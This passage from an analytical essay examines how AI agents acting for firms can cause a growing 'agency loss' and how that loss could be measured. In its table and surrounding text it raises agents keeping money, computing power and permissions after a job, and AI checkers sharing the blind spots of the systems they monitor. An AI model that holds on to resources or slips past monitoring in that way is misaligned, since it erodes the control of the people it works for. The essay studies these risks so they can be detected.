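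Ben Garfinkel objects that life has kept improving since the industrial revolution despite a growing reliance on proxies such as profits. Anyone who expects proxies to ruin us should therefore explain why they haven't already. One answer is that companies and governments still needed people throughout that period. Carvalho adds that the benefits of industrialisation reached most people slowly, after great upheaval and political reforms such as universal suffrage. Workers who could strike or revolt helped force those reforms, but workers might have less leverage if AI systems could do their jobs.

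The example of 69 good years followed by a collapse is another, weaker answer. It shows that a long improvement is compatible with a growing loss, but a theory that fits both improvement and decline needs other evidence to support it.

The principal can also stop delegating. Suppose the kitchen-scale maker's boxes would cost $100,000 with a faithful agent and $112,000 if an employee bought them. If the firm can measure the agency loss, that loss cannot stay above $12,000 for long, because the firm will dismiss its agent once the total cost passes $112,000. Two years later, the employee has left and some suppliers deal only with AI agents. If buying without an agent would now cost $130,000, the loss can reach $30,000 before the firm has a reason to stop delegating. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would weaken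 this protection even before AI agents take over the work. Competition can weaken it too. In the example with two scale makers, a firm that takes back control on its own falls from 96 to 90.

### Telling a stable loss from a growing one

A single measurement of agency loss reveals little about where it is heading. A steady loss of 10% is less worrying than one of 4% that doubles every two years, since the second would reach 64% in eight years. The following measurements would help to tell them apart if someone repeated them every year:

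| Measurement | Stable loss | Growing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share lost on a fixed set of tasks | Flat or falling | Rising |
| Money, computing power and permissions that agents still hold after a job | Returned to the principal | Accumulating |
| Total loss along a typical delegation chain | Flat, even if the chain gets longer | Rising with each added layer |
| Cost of working without the agent | Flat | Rising |
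| Share of agent work that someone reliably checks | Keeps up with the amount of work | Falling |

Rising numbers would still not prove that rents cause further rents, because harder tasks could also raise them. A better test would be to see what happens when a rent disappears for an unrelated reason. Suppose a new law bans commissions from marketplaces. If providers then spend less on lobbying and their customers can leave more easily, the commissions were probably helping to pay for the providers' power.

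For the whole economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of language models can disempower people, points to a comparison between the work of human-AI teams and that of people alone. If the teams' work reflects human values less well but still wins more business, the loss is likely to spread.

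These measurements need a reference point that the agents do not control. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems may share the blind spots of the AI systems they check, so the share of work recorded as checked could rise while the real loss grew. The maker of kitchen scales could have an employee buy one month's boxes each year without an agent. This would show how much the firm loses by using the agent and would preserve the skill the firm needs to replace the agent.
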